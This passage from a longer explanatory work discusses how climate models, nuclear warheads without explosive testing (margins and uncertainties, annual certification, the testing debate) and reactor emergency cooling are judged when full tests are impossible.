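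She draws on other evidence besides the models' agreement. Their results match measured temperatures, there is separate evidence for many of the assumptions that vary between them, and laboratory experiments since the nineteenth century have shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. This makes her argument much stronger than a count of models. It requires the models to differ in the assumptions that might otherwise have produced the result, but not to be fully independent.

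Lloyd limits her claim to explaining past warming, and notes that a good explanation can be a poor basis for prediction. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but most exposed people don't fall ill. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out that climate models with a strong response to greenhouse gases tended to include more cooling from pollution. The models could therefore match the same past warming but give different predictions for the future, when pollution may fall. As with the soft steel and the rigid clamp, two errors can cancel under measured conditions but not under others.

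### Weighting models instead of counting them

If some models are near-copies of others, a simple average counts the same work several times. In 2017 Knutti and colleagues proposed giving each model a weight:

weight = exp(−(D/a)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(S/b)²))

Here D is how far the model's results lie from observations, and S is how far they lie from those of another model. The sum runs over all the other models. The top line reduces the weight of models that fit the observations badly, and the bottom line reduces the weight of models whose results are close to those of other models. The researchers choose a and b, which set how quickly the weight falls.

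Suppose three models fit the observations equally well. Two are identical and predict 4 degrees of warming, while the third is very different and predicts 3. The simple average is 3.67 degrees. The formula gives each identical model half the weight of the third, so the weighted average is 3.5 degrees, the same as if only one of the identical models had been included.

The weighting method works well for obvious copies. It is harder to justify for two models that merely give similar results, since they may agree because both are right. A good fit to past observations can also come from cancelling errors, as Kiehl showed. Weights can only move the answer within the range of the models' predictions. If all three models leave out a process that adds 2 degrees, no set of weights will add the missing warming.

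In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied less on the models alone because several of the newest ones projected faster warming than other evidence supported. The panel combined the models' results with the warming observed so far and with separate estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

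### What a second team can catch

Engineers who can't test a system often ask a second team to check the first team's predictions with its own code, as the American weapons laboratories do. This works well for catching mistakes that only one team is likely to make. One of the 1986 programs failed 1,297 times because of a single wrong letter in a line of code, and another programmer would be very unlikely to make the same slip in the same place. A second team might also notice that the column of conductivities for the heat shield is headed "k × 10²", or find that its answer changes with a finer grid when the first team's didn't.

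Comparing two teams' simulations is much less likely to catch an error in something both teams rely on than a mistake made by only one. If both simulate a generator using the same incorrect table of oil thicknesses, their results will be wrong in the same direction. If both teams trained in warm countries and never learned that diesel contains wax, both programs will leave it out. They may also share a theory that fails at −40, or misread the same ambiguous sentence in the specification.

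Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, since it proves that at least one team is wrong. If the teams trace each difference and correct the program at fault, both programs improve, but the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they share, because those produced no differences to trace. Their final agreement is partly a product of the corrections, much like a match after calibration. The engineer should therefore ask both teams to write down their predictions before they see each other's, and keep a record of how far apart they were.

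Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers work out which failures their designs could have in common, then change the designs to avoid them. The hospital can do the same by asking where the two simulations could share a mistake. If the oil table is the only reason the teams tend to be wrong together, having the second team chill some oil and measure its thickness itself would raise the confidence justified by two matching predictions from 87.5 to 94 per cent. A third program that used the same table would add much less.

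## How are nuclear weapons certified without nuclear tests?

The American weapons laboratories check one another's simulations, but they don't rely on simulation alone. Since 1993 they have worked within the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which gathers evidence about the warheads without exploding them. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the part of each warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia is responsible for the rest, including the components that arm and fire it.

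When the laboratory directors certify a weapon, they declare that it meets the military's requirements for how it must perform and what it must withstand on the way from storage to its target.

### What the laboratories have to go on

The oldest evidence is the archive of past test explosions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that only a few of these tests aimed to collect data on the uncertainty about a particular part of the weapon. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) wrote *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. They found that the archive held too little data for confident statistics, and thought this would remain true even if testing resumed. They still wanted the laboratories to put the records of failed tests into a searchable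 database and train new designers on them, since failures show where a design stops working.

Surveillance means examining weapons from the stockpile for signs of change. Designers generally planned for about 20 years of service, but by 2006 many weapons were close to 30 years old. Inspectors may find that a material has deteriorated, but they can't tell from that alone whether the weapon would still work. Replacing the part doesn't settle this either. As GAO notes, workers made the original weapons essentially by hand, and some of the production lines no longer exist, so a new part may differ slightly from the one designers tested.

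Experiments make up for some of what is lost without nuclear tests. Besides imploding plutonium and its substitutes, researchers use the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that fuses fuel in small capsules. *Testimony of Secretary of Energy Christopher Wright* (Wright, Williams and Walsh, 2026) reports a record yield of 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules delivered to the target. These experiments reach temperatures and pressures typical of nuclear explosions. But 8.6 megajoules is only about the energy of two kilograms of TNT, so researchers still have to extrapolate to a weapon.

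Simulations connect this evidence to the warheads in service. According to Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, programs in the testing era often contained ad hoc multipliers that made the results match the data. Those programs worked best for limited interpolation between tests. In 2009 the laboratories still used four such "knobs", much like the drag factor in the generator simulation. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes the four together as the largest gap in scientific understanding of nuclear explosions. The laboratories' fastest computer, El Capitan, can now perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second. That speed allows finer grids, but they can't make up for physics missing from the programs.

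Finally, experts have to judge which old tests are relevant and how far to trust each result. Eardley and colleagues suggested measuring the experts' reliability by counting the tests that surprised them, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a yield when nobody expected one. From informal conversations they estimated about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 per cent, and they proposed that an independent historian do a proper count. They thought the figure probably overstates the risk of human error for today's warheads, which designers have tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. But in each of those cases the test exposed the mistake, and without tests a similar mistake could go unnoticed.

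### From evidence to a ratio

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a shared way to weigh this evidence, called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who then held senior weapons posts at the two laboratories, describe it as an adaptation of standard engineering practice.

Experts first divide the weapon's operation into stages. For each stage, they choose a quantity that must reach a certain level, or stay within a certain range, for the weapon to work. Los Alamos calls that range a *performance gate*. Livermore instead starts with credible ways the weapon could fail and uses them to draw up a *watch list* of things to monitor.

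Eardley and colleagues explain the next step with a petrol engine. A strong enough spark ignites the fuel, and a stronger one hardly changes the energy released, but if the spark is slightly too weak, the fuel doesn't burn. This sudden drop in performance is called a *cliff*. Engineers often estimate errors by assuming that a small change in an input produces a proportionally small change in the result. That assumption fails near a cliff, so engineers ask how far the spark's strength is from the point where ignition fails.

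That distance is the margin, M. The uncertainty, U, covers how far the real spark might fall below its estimate and how far the real threshold might exceed its own. Goodwin and Juzaitis want M/U to be significantly greater than 1 for every critical item.

In an invented example, a component must deliver at least 80 units of energy to start the next stage. Simulations and experiments suggest that it will deliver 100, so the margin M is 20. The engineers put the uncertainty at 5 for the output and 3 for the threshold, so U is 8 and M/U is 2.5. Years later, surveillance shows that a material has deteriorated. The estimated output falls to 92, which reduces M to 12, and U rises to 10 because nobody knows exactly how the aged material behaves. The ratio drops to 1.2, still above 1 but uncomfortably close to it.

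Now suppose a second ageing effect that nobody has thought of takes away another 5 units. The best estimate should be 87 and the ratio 7/10, or 0.7, but the engineers still calculate 1.2.

| Component | Best estimate | M | U | M/U | Chance of falling short if U is one standard deviation | Chance of falling short if U is two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.6% | under 0.0001% |
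| Aged, as the engineers see it | 92 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 12% | 0.8% |
| Aged, with the unrecognised loss | 87 | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 24% | 8% |

The last two columns assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

If someone had suspected the second effect but been unable to measure it, the engineers could have added 5 to U. The ratio would then have been 12/15, or 0.8, and they would have known to investigate. The ratio's reliability depends on which effects the engineers included in U.

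Two components with the same ratio can also differ in how well they withstand an unexpected loss. A component that should deliver 85 units with an uncertainty of 2 has a ratio of 2.5, the same as the new component in the table. An unsuspected loss of 5 units would lower the new component's ratio to 1.9 but leave the other component with no margin. Research on known effects can reduce U and may fully justify a higher ratio, but unlike extra margin, it doesn't protect against an effect that nobody has listed.

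The ratio needed depends on what U means. If U is an absolute limit on the error, any ratio above 1 is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, a ratio of 3 gives about 99.9 per cent assurance. Eardley and colleagues need a ratio of only 2 for this, because they subtract U from the margin first. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the ratio has to be much higher. Eardley and colleagues compare such errors to the everyday possibility that something is "broken".

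The ratio also depends on how the uncertainties are combined. Goodwin and Juzaitis add them, so 5 and 3 became 8. If the two are independent, the square-root rule from the beam example gives 5.8 instead, and the new component's ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.4 without any change to the component.

### What reviewers found

When Eardley and colleagues reviewed QMU in 2004, most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied had ratios between 2 and 10. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so its designers introduced a change that would raise it to a high value but cause a small drop elsewhere. This is good evidence that QMU helps people find weak points, but it doesn't show that the ratios are accurate, since nobody checked them by exploding a weapon.

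The reviewers called the method highly promising but unfinished, and found that people at the laboratories meant different things by it. Some senior designers worried that younger ones were turning to simulations instead of studying the test data. Some younger designers feared an endless search for impossibly exact answers to badly posed questions. In the briefings, the laboratories spent much more time on reducing uncertainties than on increasing margins, and seemed to treat the two as separate. But changing a weapon to increase its margin can add uncertainty, because nobody has tested the changed version.

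GAO's auditors pointed out that Goodwin and Juzaitis had not defined "significantly". Livermore officials showed the auditors a ratio for one important failure mode, but admitted that their method of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos officials preferred not to give a single ratio, partly because the Defense Department might think the method was more formal than it was. The laboratories also disagreed about which of them were using QMU. Livermore and Los Alamos officials said that Sandia didn't need it because Sandia could run hundreds of experiments on its components. Sandia officials replied that they couldn't afford enough tests of every component, and couldn't test any of them in a nuclear explosion.

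The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories' weapons work, objected that QMU was already working and that the auditors hadn't given it enough credit. The NNSA had reported that the development of QMU was 10 per cent complete in 2004, but its officials couldn't show the auditors how they measured progress.

Some of the confusion remained in 2009, when the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reported that Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations and Livermore at one. If the standard deviation for the aged component is 10, Livermore would report a ratio of 1.2 and Los Alamos 0.6. The two laboratories also defined an important threshold differently. The council's committee welcomed competing methods because competition could show which worked best, but it had seen no organised attempt to compare them.

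The estimates of U were weak too. According to the National Research Council, the laboratories concentrated on varying the inputs to their simulations and measuring how much the results changed. For the steel beam, this would mean reporting the uncertainty from the stiffness and the wall thickness but leaving out numerical error and missing physics. People who work this way often assume, without saying so, that an imperfect program still responds correctly to changes in its inputs. The range of results also depends on which inputs they vary, and varying more of them would almost certainly widen it.

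The Council uses an invented example to show that a 90 per cent chance that a type of device will work can mean two different things. It may mean that manufacturing varies and one device in ten will fail, in which case using two devices gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. Or it may mean that the devices are all alike, and there is a 10 per cent chance that analysts are wrong about a material and every device will fail. In that case, adding a second device does not improve the odds. Errors in a simulation tend to affect every warhead of a type in this way, because the same simulation is used to assess them all.

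Even a complete set of ratios wouldn't directly give the chance that the whole weapon works. Suppose ten stages each have a ratio of 2.5, with U as one standard deviation. Each stage has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding, but if the stages are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 94 per cent. They may not be independent, because a stage that barely succeeds may give the next one a poor start. GAO reports that in 2004 an advisory council saw no evidence of a method, even in principle, for calculating an overall probability. Officials at Livermore and Los Alamos responded that they didn't try to calculate one.

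### Is the list complete?

The laboratories had identified only some of the relevant stages by 2009. According to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, in the 2007 assessment they applied QMU explicitly to just one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important. A Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". Even this limited use helped Los Alamos make two design changes that should give one warhead more margin, and close an investigation that had been open for nine years.

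Goodwin and Juzaitis think the most daunting problems are the ones nobody knows about yet. They recommend outside advisers and *red teams*, separate groups with the power to question all of the designers' work and start their own investigations. They also warn that, based on history, the laboratories should expect a major surprise in the stockpile every few years.

Eardley and colleagues were less worried. They thought there was little in nuclear weapon design that designers as a group didn't understand qualitatively, and that people who invoke unknown problems can block any alternative to new tests. The warning is fair, since nobody can prove that a list of possible problems is complete. But designers can understand a new weapon well and still fail to foresee how its materials will change over forty years. If surprises do come every few years, the laboratories have good reason to want more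 margin than their calculated uncertainties require.

The 2009 committee warned that applying QMU blindly could hide a failure mechanism, because a change that improves one ratio might cause the weapon to fail in a different way. For example, a change that makes a weapon more certain to work when fired might make it less safe in an accident.

According to Schroeder, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, one version of QMU also includes people's confidence in the assessment itself, but there are still no formal processes for determining it. The National Research Council nonetheless judged QMU "sound and valuable", mainly as a way to organise evidence and decide where to spend money. This is a weaker claim than that the ratios measure the chance of success.

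### Certifying a new design

Congress also wanted to know whether QMU could help certify a proposed replacement warhead without nuclear tests. The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that it could in principle, if the new design is "close" enough to designs that worked in past tests. The laboratories would have to show that they understood the physics, and use experiments to bridge any gaps between the new design and the old tests. The council's committee strongly preferred a design that lay between two tested ones, and wanted margin-to-uncertainty ratios above about 3.

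The laboratories had no agreed measure of how close one design is to another. To define one, they first have to know which properties matter. The direction of a change matters too, because a large change away from failure can be safer than a small change toward it. The committee suggested checking any proposed measure against past failures and the repairs that fixed them, since a measure that rated a failed design as close to a successful one would clearly be missing something.

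The committee also cited the Hiroshima bomb, which nobody had tested before its use, as evidence that certification without testing is sometimes possible. This is weak evidence, since one success rules out very little. Designers in 1945 could predict yields only to within a factor of two, which wouldn't be acceptable today.

How closely new weapons resemble tested designs has become a more urgent question. Wright and colleagues write that the NNSA will no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and will focus on producing weapons. The agency intends to demonstrate novel systems within two years and have them ready for the military within another two. The more these systems differ from tested designs, the less the old tests can support their certification.

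### The annual assessment

The president has required a yearly assessment of the stockpile since 1995. As the National Research Council described the process in 2009, it begins with the engineers responsible for each weapon. Their laboratory reviews the work at several levels, including a review by a red team with members from other laboratories and from outside the laboratories. Senior weapons officials at Sandia and at the design laboratory responsible for the weapon sign the report. The three laboratory directors also each write to the energy secretary, stating whether the country needs an underground nuclear test and whether the laboratories' methods for evaluating the stockpile are adequate.

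Advisers to Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, do a separate review. They include retired weapons designers and former commanders of nuclear operations. The head of Strategic Command then reports to the defence secretary, and the defence and energy secretaries send the president a letter about the safety and reliability of the stockpile and the need for testing. The Council thought outsiders could review the laboratories' approach but couldn't do their own analysis, because most of the expertise is inside the weapons community. Reviewers may therefore miss some of the same problems that the designers miss.

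A director can say that no test is needed and still have doubts about a warhead, if she thinks a new part or a non-nuclear experiment would deal with them better than an explosion. Eardley and colleagues make a related distinction between reliability, which analysts may be able to quantify, and the confidence the president needs, which they say "is not a number like M/U".

The latest published assessment was again that the United States doesn't need a nuclear test. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 13 May 2026 that the head of Strategic Command had joined the laboratory leaders in certifying the stockpile, according to TASS. Gulf News' *Iran 'weeks away' from nuclear threshold, warns US* quotes his reply to Senator Jacky Rosen: "To assure the reliability of our weapons, there is no need for explosive testing." In the official transcript, the Senate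 Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security* (2026), Senator Jack Reed says that the laboratory directors and the head of the NNSA have reached the same conclusion for 25 consecutive years.

According to TASS, Wright added that the president might have "other reasons" for a test. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, agreed on the technical question but said the decision was also geopolitical and political.

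## Does better understanding make up for the missing nuclear tests?

Every year the laboratory directors report that they don't need a nuclear test, and some critics doubt that the directors can know this. John Hopkins and David Sharp set out the scientific objection in their 2019 article *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute, called for new tests in September 2025. Miller wrote his assessment two months later to answer Schneider.

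Miller has a stake in the dispute. He designed weapons at Livermore in the 1970s and was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests. In March 1992 he told a House panel that the country wouldn't be ready for much tighter limits on testing until the laboratories found other ways to vouch for the weapons and preserve their designers' judgement. He then joined the small team that, according to Reis and colleagues, first worked out the stewardship strategy, and he directed Livermore from 2006 to 2012. He now thinks the laboratories have met the condition he set in 1992. His view carries some weight because he set that condition before anyone knew whether they could meet it, but he is also judging a programme he helped plan and lead.

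### Predictions without results

Hopkins and Sharp accept that simulations have improved and that somebody may one day write a program that reliably predicts how a warhead will perform. But in their view, only a record of correct predictions can show that a program is reliable, and nobody can build up such a record for today's warheads without exploding some.

Miller replies that the laboratories regularly make such predictions. They do, but they don't find out whether the predictions are right, so making them regularly doesn't show that they are accurate.

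His better answer is that designers now check a program against all the old tests in a broad category at once, often without much recalibration. One such category covers all warheads that use insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off by accident. Designers used to recalibrate their programs for individual tests, and sometimes needed different settings for two tests in the same design family. No single approach can yet describe the whole archive of tests.

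These matches are better evidence than a fit to one test, but weaker than predictions made in advance. If designers of a hypothetical program with four adjustable factors reset those factors for each of ten old tests, matching all ten shows almost nothing. If they set the factors once, using four of the tests, the program could still fail the other six. If a program with the wrong physics had an even chance of matching each of those six, it would match them all only one time in 64, so six matches would multiply the odds that the program's physics is right by 64.

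But designers already know how the old tests came out. If they try 20 wrong versions of the physics and keep whichever fits, they have about a 27 per cent chance of finding one that matches all six tests. The gain then shrinks from a factor of 64 to less than four. The laboratories could recover some of that gain by asking designers who joined after 1992 to predict the old tests before seeing the results, although the programs would still reflect what earlier designers knew.

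Hopkins and Sharp point out that nearly all the archived tests used newly made devices. A simulation program could therefore match every archived result and still be completely wrong about how devices age.

### The missing energy

Miller's best example of progress is the energy balance problem. In the 1960s, Livermore developed its first two-dimensional programs for simulating how radiation and matter move in a warhead. When designers applied them to real tests, the tests seemed to violate conservation of energy. Designers worked around the discrepancy with what SLDinfo's workshop account, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* (2012), calls a "fudge factor". Researchers eventually explained it through better theory, better simulation and new experiments, and the work received an Energy Department prize in 2011.

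A factor fitted to old designs, like the generator's drag factor, is a poor guide to a changed design because nobody knows what physical effect it represents. Physicists who know where the energy goes can calculate how much will go there when the dimensions change. This knowledge is a reason for more confidence, and they gained it without any explosive test.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much more, since Miller only outlines the solution. The work may also have been unfinished in 2011. In the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the committee still expected experiments at the National Ignition Facility to bring progress on energy balance.

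The story also partly supports the critics. Designers produced weapons for decades with programs that got the energy wrong, and the adjustments hid the missing physics whenever a calculation matched a test. They knew something was wrong only because they had test results to compare with their calculations.

### Old parts and small changes

Since the tests, warheads have aged and engineers have replaced some of their parts. Hopkins and Sharp warn that small changes can have large effects on a nuclear explosion, particularly when several act together. Some designs are also sensitive to minor defects because the warheads had to be small and light enough for their missiles, and nobody can be sure in advance which details matter.

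Miller answers that researchers can measure the effects of ageing separately. They can test old high explosive directly. For some changes they can run smaller experiments, because the same equations apply at any scale. Where a material's internal structure has changed, they compare old samples with new ones. They then weigh the uncertainties against the margins, and so far they have judged every risk minimal.

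This fits the plan that Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, described in Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). Researchers would divide the explosion into its main processes and measure each one instead of guessing, as with the strips of steel cut for the beam. They would then combine the models and compare the result with old tests.

The combined effects of ageing are harder to assess. Suppose a component has a margin of 10 units, and three kinds of ageing each reduce that margin by 4. The component can survive any one of them, but not all three, which add up to a reduction of 12. If the effects also influence one another, engineers have to simulate the combination instead of just adding them up. Nobody has checked such a simulation against the explosion of an aged warhead.

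More margin would help whether or not the simulation is right. Miller says the laboratories increase margins at every opportunity and can do so without adding fissile material. According to the National Research Council, some warheads had relatively high ratios of margin to uncertainty in 2012, while others had relatively low ratios. The warning from Hopkins and Sharp therefore matters more for some warheads than for others.

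Replacing old parts resets the ageing clock, as the council's committee notes, but factories have to make the new parts correctly. They produced a material called Fogbank for the W76 warhead in the 1980s and stopped in the mid-1990s. Recertifying the process later took substantial effort, which ended only in 2008.

### What tests never proved

Schneider compares stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. Miller replies that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. He also claims that nuclear tests never certified a weapon. The laboratories ran too few tests, under too few conditions, to measure reliability. Experts always certified weapons by judgement, considering the tests along with calculations, margins and other experiments.

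The statistics of tests without failures support the argument that nuclear tests proved less about reliability than people remember. If so, that lowers confidence in the original certifications without raising confidence in the simulations.

Nuclear tests also showed designers when they were wrong. Hopkins and Sharp argue that a ban on testing increases reliance on expert judgement while removing the tests that used to correct it, and Miller's reply doesn't address this. Today's designers learn from implosion experiments, laser shots and the other laboratory's calculations, but these can reveal mistakes about only parts of the process. Miller says the refurbished warheads are no more "new" than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet, but designers can't test a whole warhead the way the car's owner can test the car by starting it.

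Hopkins and Sharp also complain that the standard has slipped from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". This is partly unfair, because a measured margin is positive evidence and the old direct evidence came from new warheads. But their complaint applies to a common argument for stewardship, that no problem requiring a nuclear test has appeared since testing stopped.

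The weight of that argument depends on how likely anyone was to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a warhead type has a serious fault:

| Chance that inspectors would find the fault | Chance that it exists after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 0%, because only a nuclear test would reveal it | 10% |

The National Research Council's committee was "gravely concerned" about possible shortcomings in surveillance. Funding had fallen from $195 million in 2007 to $158 million in 2009, and the programme hadn't been supplying the data needed for future assessments of ageing. The government then promised more money.

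### The last time testing stopped

The United States also stopped testing from 1958 to 1961, and Schneider thinks the results should worry people. *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg, 2026) presents a symposium where Schneider said that four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only more tests could resolve. Schneider quoted a 1987 report to Congress by George Miller and two co-authors, which found that many W47 warheads, built for the Polaris missile, would have been duds. It also found that a third of the weapons fielded after 1958 underwent nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems.

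Miller answers that many of these cases come from the early days of the modern stockpile, that such faults are extremely unlikely now, and that simulations have since explained many of the old anomalies. The W47 is indeed a poor guide to an ageing warhead whose design passed its tests. The moratorium is more relevant to new designs, since a Livermore designer quoted by Schneider found that many warheads introduced during it had fatal defects. The figure of one third is harder to dismiss because it covers a period mostly after testing resumed, so it probably includes weapons that were tested before deployment.

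Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official, told the symposium about a warhead type still in the stockpile that failed a nuclear test before 1992. Engineers changed the design and the servicing, but the moratorium prevented them from testing the fix. Scheber says nobody has explained the failure, but he also says he hasn't had access to details of warhead reliability for years, so somebody may have explained it without his knowing.

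A simulation that reproduced this failure without retuning would be more impressive than one that matched another success. Only about 2 per cent of tests surprised the designers, by Eardley and colleagues' rough count, so a program that merely repeated the designers' expectations would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

### How far from the tested designs?

Miller says stewardship works as long as changes are well grounded in the old test data and the margins are sufficient. In 1974 he joined a team designing part of a bomb called the B77, using new concepts that the available design tools couldn't handle. The design didn't perform as expected. Miller took charge, and within about four months his group had designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one.

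As understanding improves, engineers become more willing to change tested designs. In 2002 the National Research Council's experts considered changes to nuclear components risky and best avoided. By 2012, partly because of better understanding, the government was considering the use of components from other tested warheads, or altered versions of them. The council's committee thought this could be acceptable case by case. It also judged that the country could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without nuclear tests for the foreseeable future if it maintained adequate margins, surveillance, factories, research and skilled staff.

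A team that understands its warhead much better but also changes it much more may therefore end up no surer that the warhead works.

Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, points out that even a fully valid annual certification covers only existing weapons. Payne, a former defence official who co-founded Schneider's institute, thinks the need for tests depends on which weapons the country will want next. His examples include very-low-yield warheads and warheads for attacking protected bunkers. The National Research Council's committee similarly accepted that some new weapons might need tests. Miller's limit is compatible with this, so on new designs the two sides disagree more about which weapons to build than about physics.

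Miller worries that the people judging the present stockpile may overestimate what they know. He recommends an extensive outside review with access to all the data, including classified data. The last one, he says, took place in 1999, a long gap for a programme that depends so heavily on expert judgement.

### What could one new test reveal?

A successful full-yield test of a warhead taken from the stockpile would nearly rule out the possibility that ageing has ruined every warhead of that type. But a single success would show little about rarer faults or about the other types, and the stockpile had seven main designs in 2012. Testers would probably have to modify the warhead first, as they did in the testing era. Miller expects that the few demonstration tests Schneider proposes would succeed.

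To check the simulations with a nuclear test, designers would choose a device for which good and bad programs gave clearly different answers, and write down their predictions first. According to Scheber, testing stopped so abruptly that the laboratories never got to run tests designed to check the programs they have since developed. One such test could reveal more about those programs than exploding a warhead that everyone expects to work. But if the device was new, the test would reveal little about how warheads age.

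The size of the explosion matters too. During the first moratorium, American researchers ran *hydronuclear* tests, which start a chain reaction but release very little energy. These tests released no more than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive would. Miller thinks today's experiments without a sustained chain reaction are much more useful than those tests. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, instead cites John Foster, another former Livermore director, who said that tests yielding less than a ton could give high confidence in how weapons perform at low yield.

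Researchers could learn more from tests of up to 500 tons. A 1995 JASON report, also cited by Schneider, found that such tests would let them study the ignition of the fusion gas that boosts the primary, a critical step towards the primary's full yield. People who argue about "low-yield testing" should therefore specify the yield, because 500 tons is more than two million times four-tenths of a pound.

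### Technical need and political motive

In October 2025, President Trump gave a political reason for resuming nuclear tests, saying the United States would test "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Vice President Vance added a technical reason, that the country sometimes has to test its arsenal to make sure it works. Energy Secretary Wright then said that the planned tests involved other parts of the weapons and no nuclear explosions. Goodman and Mallin report in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that the laboratories had completed their latest certification on 22 September, weeks before the president's announcement. Both are retired government officials, and Mallin is now a fellow at Sandia.

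In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that "equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests, and accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty said its instruments had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Schneider was still citing such tests in May 2026 to justify the president's order. If true, the accusations may affect what the United States wants to do, but they are irrelevant to whether its warheads work.

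Franklin Miller, a former White House and Pentagon official who also spoke at the symposium, believes that Russia and China have conducted nuclear tests, but thinks the United States should decide whether to test based on its own needs. Since the weapons experts see no technical need for a test, he doesn't support one now.

He also says that in the 1990s the laboratory directors favoured allowing tests with extremely low yields, then backed a complete ban after Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened to cut their budgets. If this is accurate, directors can give way to political pressure, which supports Schneider's description of certification as "quasi-political". The certification of September 2025 doesn't show whether the directors would resist pressure to call for a test, because it came before the president's announcement.

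The National Research Council's committee listed four technical reasons for a limited number of tests:

- developing a weapon with new characteristics that only testing could validate
- confirming a problem in the stockpile or certifying its solution
- understanding a technical surprise from another country
- checking procedures for making a weapon safe

The committee says that a test to show resolve or respond to another country's test would have "no specific technical objectives". In *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*, the Federation of American Scientists asks Congress to ensure that any new tests are conducted for technical rather than political reasons.

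A political test would also be quicker to arrange than a technical one. The National Research Council cites a task force that included the three laboratory directors and estimated that a very limited test to signal readiness would take 6 to 10 months. The government thought a test with specific technical objectives could take up to 36 months.

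## How do other industries certify what they cannot test in full?

Civil regulators face a problem similar to that of the weapons laboratories. They approve reactors that will never be tested in a full-scale accident, airliners that must stay intact at speeds no test pilot flies, heart pumps that haven't yet supported a patient, and a waste burial site that must work for ten thousand years. In each case, simulation provides some of the evidence that testing does not. The industries differ in what they test, what they simulate, what the regulator requires of the simulation, and what happens after approval.

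### Reactors: breaking a pipe on paper

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Emergency pumps have to get water back to the fuel before the *cladding*, the metal tubing around it, overheats. Operators can test the pumps and valves, but nobody breaks the main pipe of a commercial reactor to see whether everything works together.

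Researchers stage the accident in smaller models instead. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, they used a real reactor with roughly a sixtieth of the power of a commercial plant. Most other facilities use electric heaters in place of fuel.

A scale model can't shrink every feature of a plant in proportion. Suppose researchers keep the full height, so that water falls as it would in the plant, but reduce the cross-section to a hundredth of its area. The vessel then has a tenth of the diameter, and each litre of water touches ten times as much wall. Hot walls will therefore boil off more of the water than they would in the plant, and someone has to work out how much difference that makes.

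The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, judges emergency cooling by calculation. Its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, limits the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the amount of hydrogen produced. Companies must calculate the effects of pipe breaks of different sizes in different places, enough to be sure of including the worst.

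The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued these limits in 1974 along with rules for the calculation, called Appendix K. Companies had to make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20 per cent more heat after the chain reaction stopped than the standard at the time gave. With this approach, nobody needs to understand the accident very precisely. But an assumption that is pessimistic about one result can be optimistic about another, just as assuming a low conductivity was pessimistic for one face of the heated plate and optimistic for the other.

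The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988) allows companies to use a *best-estimate* calculation, which aims to be realistic, instead of following Appendix K. A company that chooses this option must compare its program with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits.

Suppose the pessimistic calculation for a plant gives 2,150 °F and the best estimate is 1,600 °F. With the uncertainty included, the company can be 95 per cent sure of staying below 1,900 °F. Nothing about the plant has changed, but the margin the company can claim has grown from 50 degrees to 300. If the uncertainty is right, this is a warranted gain in confidence. The company may then ask to run the reactor at higher power, which uses up some of the 250 extra degrees and could leave the plant with less real margin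 than it had when people understood the accident less well.

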